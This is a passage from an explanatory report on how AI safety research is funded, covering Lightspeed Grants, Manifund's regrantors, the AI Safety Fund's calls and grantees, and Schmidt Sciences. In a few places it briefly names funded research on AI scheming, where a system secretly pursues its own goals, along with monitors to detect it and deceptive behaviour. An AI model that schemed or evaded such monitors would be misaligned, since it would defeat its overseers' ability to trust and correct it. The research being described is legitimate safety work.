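Some of the second-tranche amounts look more like an algorithm's output than anyone's considered view of a project. Eight people or groups received exactly $1,000 on top of their earlier awards. Two others received $1,000 in total, which is a fifth of the minimum request and hardly worth the paperwork. The S-Process had distributed money in $1,000 steps in 2021, so these projects may each have been selected for a single step before the budget ran out.

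The purpose of much of the money is hard to find. For 68 of the 95 awards, worth about $4.7 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list gives the purpose as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement", but Lightcone does not seem to have published that announcement. For many individual researchers, the only public description of the work is a three-word label. Lightcone also does not seem to have published any later evaluation of what the grants achieved.

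### How Lightspeed's awards reduced the Survival and Flourishing Fund's

The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its own round in the second half of 2023, with separate evaluators but many of the same applicants. To avoid giving anyone too much, Lightspeed settled its awards first. The fund's Recommenders then decided how much a project should get in total, subtracted Lightspeed's award, and recommended the rest.

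A small award from the fund in that round can therefore mean either that its Recommenders disliked a project or that they thought Lightspeed had already given it nearly enough. For example, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group received $231,500 from Lightspeed and only $12,000 from the fund, and the published figures cannot show which explanation applies.

Speculation Grants complicate the amounts further. Orthogonal, a small group that works on theoretical alignment research, has four figures on its line of the list:

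- $493,000 is Lightspeed's full recommendation.
- $438,000 is the part of it in the first tranche, which leaves $55,000 for the second.
- $0 is the recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own round.
- $275,000 is a Speculation Grant that Orthogonal had already won.

The Speculation Grant was larger than the second tranche and the fund's recommendation combined, so it replaced both. Orthogonal was due $438,000 plus $275,000, or $713,000. The first figure, $493,000, understates its support by $220,000, and adding Lightspeed's recommendation to the Speculation Grant would count $55,000 twice.

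For three other recipients, a Speculation Grant replaced Lightspeed's whole award. The largest was the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains new alignment researchers. Lightspeed recommended $297,818 for it, but it already had a Speculation Grant of $885,000 and got nothing more. Across all four cases, about $451,000 of the $9.62 million added nothing to what the recipients received.

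Some of the remaining money may also have replaced grants that Tallinn would have made anyway. The fund had expected to distribute $9 million to $21 million in that round, and its own recommendations totalled $9.16 million, near the bottom of the range. However, 82 of Lightspeed's 95 awards, worth about $6.85 million, went to projects that received nothing through the fund's round. Many of these awards went to individuals, whom a process built for organisations would have served badly, so most of Lightspeed's money probably reached people who would not otherwise have received it.

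### Late decisions and late payments

Lightspeed gave many people quick answers but was slower to confirm and pay its grants. Applications closed on 6 July 2023, and Lightcone originally planned to announce the main grants on 6 August. On 29 July, Habryka wrote to more than 200 applicants who had asked for both a venture grant and consideration in the main round. He told them that the time for venture grants was over, a final decision would probably come on 14 August, and money would go out by the end of August.

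One applicant who had asked for a quick decision got it within a week but still had no cheque two months later. She could manage without the money, but she thought reliability mattered more than speed because people plan around the date they are given. Another applicant waited several months for an answer, then learned that the email with Lightspeed's decision had bounced.

Habryka acknowledged the delays at the time, though he said the vast majority of unsuccessful applicants had heard on schedule. The main delay came from waiting for Tallinn to decide how much to give and through which evaluators. Habryka had allowed a week for this but came to expect three, because Tallinn was busy and hard to reach. The number of applications had also led to administrative mistakes, and evaluators had to redo some of their figures, which added about four days. The system for paying venture grants still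 needed legal and financial arrangements. In the meantime, Habryka offered advances to venture grant winners and was willing to tell other applicants how likely they were to be funded.

He later remembered the round more favourably. In the EA Forum discussion *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, he wrote that everyone had heard back about a quick grant within two weeks, and that Lightspeed had announced the main decisions at the deadline or a week or two after it. The email of 29 July, 23 days after applications closed, is hard to reconcile with the two-week claim. Another participant in the discussion agreed that decisions had taken much longer than expected, but praised the communication and found Lightspeed much better than the Long-Term Future Fund. There is no public record of when most grantees received their money.

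### Why there was no second round

Lightcone had said it would probably run more rounds, but it never held a second one. In the same discussion, Habryka said this was because Lightcone lacked money to run the programme, as distinct from money to give away, and because FTX was suing Lightcone, which made it awkward to be distributing millions of dollars.

Five evaluators each received $20,000, and the round took about eight months of Lightcone's staff time. Much of that time was Habryka's. He took no salary, but valued his time at about $700,000 a year to the organisation. He thought Lightcone could not sustain further rounds without about $500,000 a year. Donors would fund grants but not the work of choosing them. Habryka named Open Philanthropy as one donor that refused to fund this work. It had given Lightcone an exit grant for much of its work outside LessWrong.

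Tallinn could have covered the shortfall, which was about 5% of what he gave away through the round. Habryka did not say whether he had asked Tallinn to cover it.

In 2026 Lightcone returned with a larger programme that charges donors for its running costs. *Lightcone Commons* describes a platform that adds a 5% fee to each grant, 3% for Lightcone and 2% for the evaluators. The same fee on Lightspeed's awards would have raised about $481,000, close to the yearly sum Habryka had said he needed. He expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz was expected to give about $5 million, so the platform starts with a wider range of donors than Lightspeed had.

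Habryka told Chen that he was very happy with the Lightspeed round, but that it had concentrated on giving grantees a good experience, and his priority with the new platform was to win over donors. Individuals can still apply, and Lightcone will find them a fiscal sponsor if their work counts as charitable. But first-round decisions were due two months after applications closed on 23 August 2026, and donors then have up to two months to pay. As with Lightspeed, anyone who needs money sooner has to find one of the people with a budget for immediate grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, describes the platform in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* as a complement to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightcone Commons has since announced its first-round grant decisions.

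## Manifund: giving budgets to individual experts

In the summer of 2023, while Lightspeed's evaluators worked through their 600 requests, a small US charity called Manifund started a programme that gives each of several experts a budget and lets them award grants on their own judgement, with no central evaluation. Manifund calls these experts regrantors and the method regranting. The FTX Future Fund had used regranting on a far larger scale in 2022 and thought it the most promising of the methods it tried. Manifund grew out of Manifold, a company that runs a website for betting on future events. Manifold got its own first investment through a Future Fund regrantor.

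### One grant from start to finish

Gavin Leech, a forecaster and researcher, co-wrote a survey of current AI safety research in 2023 and wanted to update it the next year. He posted a proposal on Manifund asking for $8,000 for a basic version or $17,000 for a fuller one. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ryan Kidd of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program (MATS), together gave him $9,000.

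When Manifund launched the programme, it explained that donors give money to the charity and either choose regrantors themselves or leave the choice to Manifund. To make a grant, a regrantor publishes the recipient's name, the amount and the reasons. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is genuine, legal and within the charity's purposes. Manifund can veto any grant, but its policy is to defer strongly to the regrantor. It credits the money to the recipient's account on its site, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund also acts as fiscal sponsor, so an independent researcher does not have to find a charity first.

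In 2023 Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks after a first conversation. By 2025 it could, when necessary, get money into a bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

Leech's proposal drew further money because it was public. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy read about it in a forum post, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000. Jesse Richardson followed up the result in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), soon after he joined Manifund's staff. The survey came out in December 2024 and got about half as many votes on LessWrong as its predecessor. Leech never produced the report for policymakers planned for the fuller version, because Open Philanthropy declined to pay for it, and he put the surplus towards the next edition. Richardson would still have backed the grant had he known all this in advance, but Nanda, who had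 made it, was less sure.

### Why trust one person

Regrantors sometimes know things about applicants that an application form would not reveal. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, gave $10,500 for introductory materials on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that some alignment researchers use to study how models change during training. Gleave had mentored the recipient and knew that he had taught extensively and had already collected the relevant papers for his master's thesis. An evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund would have needed references to learn this, and might have struggled with the mathematics.

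In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, even a project with an enthusiastic backer has to wait for the end of the round, whereas a Manifund regrantor can fund a project without waiting for anyone else. Regrantors are most similar to the fund's Speculators, but the S-Process later adjusts Speculators' budgets, while Manifund and its donors decide whether a regrantor deserves more money.

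Regrantors can also offer money to people who have not asked for it. In October 2023, the economist Joel Becker learned that Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was hesitating to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid Long $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs, a grant that a fund that waits for applications would probably not have made.

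In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund also argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Someone new to grantmaking starts with the best opportunities among the people they know, which a full-time grantmaker may never hear of. That seems right for small budgets, but by the same reasoning a regrantor's second $100,000 is likely to do less good than the first. The method should therefore grow more by adding regrantors than by enlarging their budgets.

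When the programme launched, a commenter who had worked at the Long-Term Future Fund and seen the Future Fund's regranting preferred the Long-Term Future Fund's practice of averaging several evaluators' votes to letting one person decide. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, replied that speed mattered more for grants below about $20,000, but that voting made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000. Manifund has not adopted such a threshold, and individual regrantors have since made grants of $200,000 or more.

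### Friends, spare time and publicity

Gleave was still collaborating with the man whose singular learning theory materials he funded. Their collaboration made him well informed but also gave him a reason to be generous. If Manifund forbade such grants, it would lose much of the private knowledge it wants, so it relies on publishing the regrantor's name and reasons and letting others object.

People objected when Manifund launched with $50,000 budgets for Chen and for his wife, Rachel Weinberg, who was building the site. One commenter pointed out that she had no record of choosing grants. Chen answered that he and Weinberg needed to use the site as regrantors to improve it, and that they had told the main donor. Weinberg agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker. Another commenter asked why $10,000 would not have been enough to test the software, and Chen said it might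 fund only one grant. Weinberg later became an early backer of Timaeus, the grant Manifund is proudest of.

Manifund's rules allow regrantors to fund their own projects, subject to closer checks. Manifund has also published a stricter version of these rules, which generally bars regrantors from paying themselves salaries.

Regrantors' personal networks are a subtler problem than open conflicts of interest. Most of the first regrantors came from the San Francisco Bay Area, and Weinberg regretted that few came even from Britain. One commenter wanted regrantors from Africa and Latin America. A regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that it had basically no effect on what he funded, which suggests that who regrantors know matters more than where they live.

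Later groups of regrantors included people whom Manifund had already funded. Leech became a regrantor in 2025, as did Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which was a non-profit when Manifund's regrantors first funded it. Chen and his colleagues compare this to the way successful start-up founders become investors. Choosing regrantors this way gives money to people with some record of good judgement, but researchers whom the first regrantors overlooked are less likely to have a say in who gets money next.

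Regrantors are volunteers with other jobs, and Manifund would like at least five hours a month from each. Manifund's review of 2023 found that those with the largest budgets tended to be the least active. They were in demand elsewhere, and even $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was the exception, with nine grants. Much of the rest of the money sat unspent until the last weeks of the year, when the regrantors recommended more in grants than Manifund had left, so Manifund turned down two it would otherwise have approved.

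Regrantors also waited for each other to give. Several thought that Apollo and Timaeus obviously deserved money, but none was sure whose budget it should come from. Habryka had complained about the same behaviour among large donors.

Manifund publishes every grant, which helps applicants such as Leech but excludes people who cannot accept publicity. It refers them to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Coefficient Giving. A commenter at the launch noted that exposure is worse for some grantees than others, since a web search will easily find a grant to someone with an unusual name. Donors can stay anonymous, and the person who gave most of the money in 2023 has done so.

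### Budgets from 2023 to 2025

| Cycle | Regrantors and budgets | Money and its source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Five with up to about $400,000 each, eleven with about $50,000 each | A $1.4 million pool from the anonymous donor, and $400,000 mostly from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant |
| 2024 to early 2025 | Some large budgets continued | Roughly $1.2 million spent |
| 2025 to mid-2026 | Thirteen, most with $100,000 or more | $2.25 million raised from donors whom Manifund did not name |

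The anonymous donor contributed $1.5 million and nominated the five people with large budgets. Manifund chose the other eleven, including several who had never awarded grants. These eleven contributed to 41 grants with their $400,000, while the five contributed to 15 grants with $1.4 million. Manifund rated its small budgets 8 out of 10 and its large ones 7.

Manifund sought more money in 2023 without much success. Sempere (2023) published Manifund's application to Open Philanthropy, which requested $5 million towards a planned budget of $10 million for the following year. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed both turned Manifund down. The programme, which was meant to spread decisions among many people, therefore still depended on one anonymous donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

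The 2024 figure is an estimate. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, showed 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects as of July 2026. The 2025 cycle accounts for $2.0 million of that and 2023 for about $1.9 million, which leaves about $1.2 million for 2024. Nearly half of this appears to have gone to three grants by regrantors from the first group, discussed below.

For 2025, Manifund raised $2.25 million and set budgets totaling $2.1 million. The difference is close to the 5% it asks large donors to contribute to its own costs. Regrantors had spent $1.98 million by the end of June 2026.

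Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 do not appear in the list of grants. One was Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at the philanthropic adviser Longview. Manifund preferred regrantors who had no other money to give, but had cited him as a reason to make exceptions. The three may have withdrawn, but some inactivity is also to be expected when busy people take on unpaid work.

### Where the 2025 money went

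Manifund said that regrantors would seed early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000. Of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, 86 fell within that range, 54 were below it and six were above it. The median grant was about $6,500, though the dashboard rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars. Several regrantors often contributed to the same project, but combining their grants raises the median only slightly, to about $7,500 across 88 projects.

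These grants were very small for the field. The median grant was about a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's and an eighth of Lightspeed's, and many paid for a trip to a conference or a few weeks' work. Kidd alone made 38 grants, totaling about $215,000.

Most of the money went elsewhere. The six grants above $50,000 came to $645,000, a third of the total, and the five largest recipients received 44%.

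| Recipient | Amount | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI | $365,000 | Five |
| Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | One |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | Four |
| Apart Research, which introduces technical people to AI safety research | $115,000 | Four |
| A feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI | $100,000 | Two |

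Lyptus fits the aim of finding new projects, although Becker gave it three times the intended maximum. The film was so speculative that few foundations would have considered it, and Leech supplied $97,000 of its funding. Forethought was already known, since Ethan Perez of Anthropic credited it with a large influence on his research. But Nanda invited it to apply before it had asked for funding, then gave it $200,000, the largest grant of the cycle.

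The grants to Lightcone are harder to reconcile with the programme's purpose. Manifund advised regrantors that larger funders should already know about an organisation that has raised more than $1 million, and Lightcone had raised well over that. But Open Philanthropy had cut its support, and one regrantor, Thomas Larsen, gave Lightcone's trouble with the usual funders as a reason to help. The grants therefore helped fill a gap left by Open Philanthropy, rather than supporting an organisation that larger funders had overlooked.

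Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what remained in his budget, though he said he had meant to fund individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A well-known organisation was the easy choice, because he either knew of too few such people or lacked the time to look for them.

### Manifund's successes and its doubts

Manifund's appeal for 2026 rests largely on its record. It argues that because most grants achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, a handful of successes can prove the programme's value. It lists six, including the 2023 funding of Timaeus, from which it calculates a return larger than everything its regrantors had spent. The other five vary a good deal in how strongly they support its case.

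Long's $7,200 grant is the most persuasive example. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which test whether the model might have interests of its own. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". He might have reached the same point without it, but no other funder was about to pay for the five weeks it covered.

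Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. It was then a game, but its developer later changed direction, and it now provides software for interpretability research that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, the two regrantors behind Manifund's grants to Neuronpedia and Bloom, had backed a capable person, as Manifund advises, but they could not have foreseen what he would make.

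A $25,000 Manifund regrant paid for six months of independent research by Joseph Bloom. He used it to release SAE Lens, a widely used interpretability tool, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. But Bloom also received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $25,000 from another donor through Manifund's site. The regrant was about a quarter of the total, and the Long-Term Future Fund could also count his career among its successes.

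Apollo Research received $335,000 between August and December 2023. It has since tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release and grown from eight people to about forty. Manifund admits this case is less exciting because Apollo already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It still estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. That investment would be weak evidence that Apollo's work has made AI safer.

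The remaining technical example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. In January 2024, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. The money paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions that test a model's knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from models now use WMDP as a standard test. The sixth entry is $38,000 for reporting by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

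These six entries cover seven recipients and about $741,000, roughly a quarter of what regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle. Manifund chose them in hindsight by asking an AI system to rank its past grants and taking most of the top-ranked ones. A funder that chose at random among plausible applicants in a fast-growing field would also have some impressive recipients three years later. Showing that regranting finds more such recipients would require knowing how all the grants turned out and how comparable applicants fared with other funders.

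Manifund often measures success by how much money a recipient raised later. Another weakness of this measure is that some of the later money may reflect a regrantor's public endorsement more than the quality of the work, since Manifund also says these endorsements help recipients win over larger funders. Success stories can also become exaggerated when retold. Manifund wrote in a 2026 post that Coefficient Giving paid for "the rest" of Leech's survey, but by Richardson's account, Coefficient gave $5,000 and declined to fund the part for policymakers.

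Richardson's review is a better guide because it also covers three grants he thought fitted the programme badly, though he said he had low confidence in his views. In one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a regrantor, gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to try out a new benchmark. The details were confidential, so other funders could learn little from the grant, and Epoch already had large donors. Richardson also feared that a good benchmark would help companies train more capable models.

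Hendrycks had given $250,000 to a publication run by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, and he became the publication's editor-in-chief. Richardson, who reviewed the grant, thought the publication promising. But a donor who admires the Center can give to it directly, and a regrantor is meant to find something the donor would not. Hendrycks objected that his WMDP grant would be a fairer example, since it had similar characteristics and had had time to prove itself. WMDP is one of Manifund's six successes, so if he is right about the similarity, Richardson's rule of thumb would have ruled out a successful grant.

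The third grant was $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, a French organisation that works on managing AI risks. Richardson worried that its leaders were too inexperienced to manage such fast growth. Gleave defended SaferAI as one of very few such groups to gain any influence in the European Union, and pointed out that it could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

Chen observed that each of the three cases involved a large grant from a single, very busy regrantor to an established organisation. He did not want to forbid such grants, since a known organisation may sometimes use the money better than a new one, and famous regrantors make it easier to raise funds. The 2025 programme was supposed to have more regrantors with smaller budgets, yet Nanda's grant to Forethought and Becker's to Lyptus were as large as some of the grants that had worried Richardson.

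Manifund conceded in its first review that it finds the quality of grants very hard to judge, because it picks regrantors who know more than its staff do. Outsiders can try to judge them, since Manifund requires grants to be public. For example, someone could ask independent researchers what came of every grant from one quarter of 2023, then compare the results with those of Long-Term Future Fund grants of the same size. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

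### The 2026 programme

Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million for 2026 and hoped for $5 million. With $2 million, it would give ten to fifteen regrantors $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would start fifteen people with good track records at $200,000 each and twenty others at $50,000 each, then give the rest to those who used their budgets well.

Manifund does not seem to have announced raising either amount. In a later post, it named more than thirty people it would like as regrantors, but the plan was still conditional on "If we raise $2m". Many of them had agreed, while others had not yet said whether they were interested. Manifund proposed $50,000 each, so its plan for the smaller sum had shifted towards giving more people less money each, which fits the experience of 2023. Becker's public page shows a balance of $99,164, close to one of the budgets proposed for 2026. This could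 be a 2026 budget, but it could equally be money left over from the previous cycle, when regrantors spent less than their full budgets.

Manifund also lets anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 become a self-funded regrantor, who chooses the grants while Manifund handles the contracts, payments and fiscal sponsorship. This helps donors whose money sits in a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving that usually pays only registered charities. Through Manifund they can support independent researchers, and invest in or lend to companies. Jueyan Zhang, who runs a fund called AISTOF, has used the site to invest $400,000 in Equistamp and lend the same amount to Ink & Switch, a research company.

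The option suits employees of AI companies whose shares have become valuable. Several of Manifund's best regrantors worked at such companies and had good judgement but little money to spare. Manifund now wants them to fund part of their own budgets, which could bring in far more than it has raised from outside donors.

But a self-funded regrantor is a donor with good administrative help. Regranting originally let donors who didn't know the field rely on experts who did but lacked money. An expert without wealth, such as a mathematician who knows which young theorists deserve a year's salary, still needs someone else to supply the budget, and Manifund has not reported the money for that part of its 2026 programme.

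## The AI Safety Fund and Schmidt Sciences: competitive calls on set questions

Two newer funders, the AI Safety Fund and Schmidt Sciences, have used requests for proposals, each starting with about $10 million. In a request for proposals, the funder sets the research questions and applicants compete for grants to answer them, whereas Manifund's regrantors can fund any good project they come across. Four AI companies and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit.

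### How the wording of a call selects research

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity shows the usual steps. The fund published the call on 18 November 2024, took questions for a week, posted answers on 9 December and closed applications on 20 January 2025. It listed four kinds of research it might support:

- tests of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws
- "uplift studies", which compare people working with AI to people working without it
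- tests of tricks aimed at people, such as phishing
- forecasts of how AI will change cyberattacks

Applicants could propose other topics within cybersecurity. Reviewers scored each proposal on eight criteria, including practical impact, a timeline with clear milestones, and the team's degrees, publications and record in AI safety.

The eligibility rules restricted proposals more than the list of topics did. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $600,000, and they had to focus on "frontier AI models and their deployed versions". The call linked to a definition of a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a model stops counting as frontier once a better one has been in wide use for a year.

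The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents was open to independent researchers, and its topics included scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. But proposals had to focus on deployed models, so a plan to prove when idealised agents let people switch them off would probably fail before anyone weighed the argument. It is also hard to promise milestones for a theorem within a year.

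The mathematician could instead propose testing whether commercial agents obey a command to stop, which would fit the call. The call's wording would then have changed the research, although nobody had judged the proof less valuable than the experiment.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity also accepted projects on applications of frontier models and on "relevant tools", such as software for designing biological molecules. This broader wording probably allowed the California Institute of Technology to win funding for "AI-driven Detection of Protein Mimetic Biothreats with BioSentinel". Judging by its title, the project builds a detector for dangerous proteins. The cybersecurity call had no such clause.

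Fixed questions allow reviewers to compare proposals on the same subject, and a funder can choose reviewers who know that subject well. A published call can also reach people outside the small circle of alignment researchers. Tel Aviv University's research office, for example, posted copies of the AI Safety Fund's calls on its website. A virologist or network security specialist might never hear from a Manifund regrantor, but could see that a call like these covers their work.

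The weakness of set questions is that researchers can only win money for answering ones that someone at the fund already thinks are important. This works well for biosecurity, where specialists broadly agree on what they need to measure, but badly for theoretical alignment research, where part of the work is finding out which questions make sense.

### The AI Safety Fund's two rounds

The AI Safety Fund is a project of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies set up to work on the safety of their most capable models. The fund's corporate donors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its philanthropic donors are Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The donors have not published how much each contributed.

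The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy, was to administer the fund. Its launch announcement, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the open calls came more than a year later. In the meantime, the fund gave its first grants in 2024 to researchers it had approached itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This was quicker than a competition, but it depended on whom the fund's staff and advisers knew, much as Manifund's regrants depend on regrantors' contacts.

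The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The recipients worked on biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

Two biological projects are examples of what the early money funded. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one, the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions cover problems that come up in laboratory work on viruses and include original photographs and microscope images. A model that answers them well could help someone overcome practical obstacles that textbooks leave out.

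Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, organised by the stages an attacker would go through. The Forum held back the dataset while reviewers considered whether publishing it would be dangerous.

In the second round, the fund chose 11 of the more than 100 proposals it received and awarded them a total of over $5.2 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects by title only, so the grouping below is approximate.

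| Subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | Detecting protein-based threats |
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated attempts to draw dangerous biological help from AI |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-designed experiments |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | People's performance with and without AI tools |
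| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and an uplift study |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risks from agents that can operate computers |
| Agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming |
| Agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents |
| Agents | University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of language models |
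| Unclear | FAR AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models |

The Forum names synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and audio, as one of the round's four subjects, but none of the titles mentions it. The call on agents included a section on watermarks and other ways to mark such content, but perhaps no proposal on the subject was good enough.

Several titles closely match the calls. Morgan State University's comparison of people with and without AI tools is almost exactly the uplift study that the cybersecurity call described. A request for proposals should produce such matches if the funder has chosen its questions well, but they also make the results weak evidence of what these researchers would have studied with unrestricted money.

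About seven of the 11 projects mainly concern harm that people could do with AI, such as making weapons or breaking into computers, which is AI safety but not alignment research. Apollo's project is clearly alignment research, since it tries to detect scheming. The Toronto project may come closest to theory because it borrows an idea from the study of human institutions, but it studies groups of existing language models. No title suggests that proofs or formal models are the main product.

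Together the two rounds paid out about $9.2 million in 23 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund had spent a similar amount each year before 2023, but in a few hundred grants. The average award in the AI Safety Fund's second round was about $475,000, enough to pay a team. The acceptance rate was at most 11%, less than a third of the Long-Term Future Fund's earlier rate.

If each of the at least 89 unsuccessful teams spent two weeks on its proposal, they spent over three years of work in total. The fund tried to reduce this waste by offering to pass strong applications to other philanthropists, but it has not reported how many received funding this way.

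SecureBio and Nemesys Insights both won second-round grants after completing earlier work with the fund's money. Each had shown that it could produce a usable test in a short time, which theorists will find much harder to do within a one-year grant.

### Meridian closes and the Forum takes over

Applications for the second round closed in January 2025, but the fund did not make the awards until November. The collapse of its administrator, the Meridian Institute, probably explains part of the delay. On 12 May, Meridian (2025) announced that it was running out of money and would close. It blamed a shortage of new projects and the funding climate for US non-profits. Most of its work was unrelated to AI. Shifts in public policy hurt its clients in fields such as climate and public health, and its resulting closure left the fund's competition without an administrator.

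The Forum dates the closure announcement to June. It then took over the fund and published the winners in December. A well-funded grant programme can therefore still fail applicants if the organisation running it is fragile.

The AI Safety Fund seems to have little money left. The Frontier Model Forum puts its total at $12 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million after the two rounds, and administration must have used some of that. The Forum has reserved the rest for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks".

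The Forum has not explained how narrow a project must be, but a study it was already funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, may give an idea. The study divides laboratory novices into two groups, one with access to a leading AI model and one with only the internet, and compares how well they complete a multi-step procedure. The question is precise, the method is familiar, and AI companies can use the answer to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Forum did not specify whether any of the AI Safety Fund's money paid for the study.

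There is no sign of a third round. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page listed only two. The Forum's *Publications* list, which includes briefs from as late as 31 July 2026, shows no grant announcement after December 2025. The Forum may have made small grants without announcing them, but researchers would not have found an open competition at this fund in 2026.

### Companies paying for research on their own products

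The AI Safety Fund's grantees test models that its company donors sell. A researcher who hopes for another grant, or for a job at one of these companies, has a reason to soften an embarrassing result. The companies might also use the fund to pay for tests they would have needed anyway, and get credit for philanthropy. Whoever chooses the research questions can also steer the field without interfering with any results.

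The fund's original design partly addressed these concerns. Meridian acted as an intermediary between the companies and the applicants. In each call, the AI Safety Fund declared itself independent of its funders and promised that criticism of them would not rule out a proposal. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, and reviewers favoured projects that would share their results openly unless doing so was dangerous. Because the grants covered deployed models, researchers could usually study a product already on sale without asking its maker for special access.

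Some of these protections are weaker now. The Frontier Model Forum manages the money, and its board has one member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four of the six work in policy, global affairs or public affairs. When the Forum announced the second round, it described a "rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers or explain what part, if any, the companies played.

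The winning projects do not seem to have been chosen to avoid bad news. Apollo is looking for scheming and the University of Illinois for agents that can break into computers, and either project could produce results that embarrass a donor. Apollo also works for two of the donors, but very few groups have its expertise, so a rule against all ties to the companies would have excluded some of the best applicants.

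Any donor influence on the fund is more likely to show in what the calls left out. The restriction to deployed models excluded systems that companies use internally before release. None of the three calls invited research on whether developers keep their safety commitments. The Forum's work focuses on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and two of the three calls were on biosecurity and cybersecurity. There are innocent explanations, since the fund's purpose was technical research and biological weapons are a serious danger, but the calls still fit the companies' existing agenda very well.

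In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, with Eric Schmidt's support, for work on aligning AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's own Superalignment team worked on the same problem, and the company ran the competition itself instead of using an outside body like Meridian. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, a few months after applications closed, so the recipients lost the group inside the company that had most wanted their results.

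Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports a February 2026 gift to the Alignment Project, a competitive fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Microsoft also support the fund, according to the Institute's figures. OpenAI said its money would not affect how the Institute selected projects. It also argued for research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working, including "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas".

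The AI Safety Fund also had money from OpenAI, but its rule on deployed models excluded most theoretical ideas. Company funding as such was not the obstacle, since a differently worded call with the same donors could have admitted theorists.

Companies can also support researchers with credits for their own products. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service to people doing safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Such credits can remove a real obstacle for someone running experiments, but they cannot pay a salary and are almost useless to someone writing proofs. They also give researchers a reason to build their methods around the donor's service, even if the donor gives them complete freedom in what they publish.

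### Schmidt Sciences' first 27 projects

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The programme aimed partly to draw more academics into AI safety, because university researchers often lack the money and computing power to study large models. The Center for AI Safety offered computing support and OpenAI offered access to its models.

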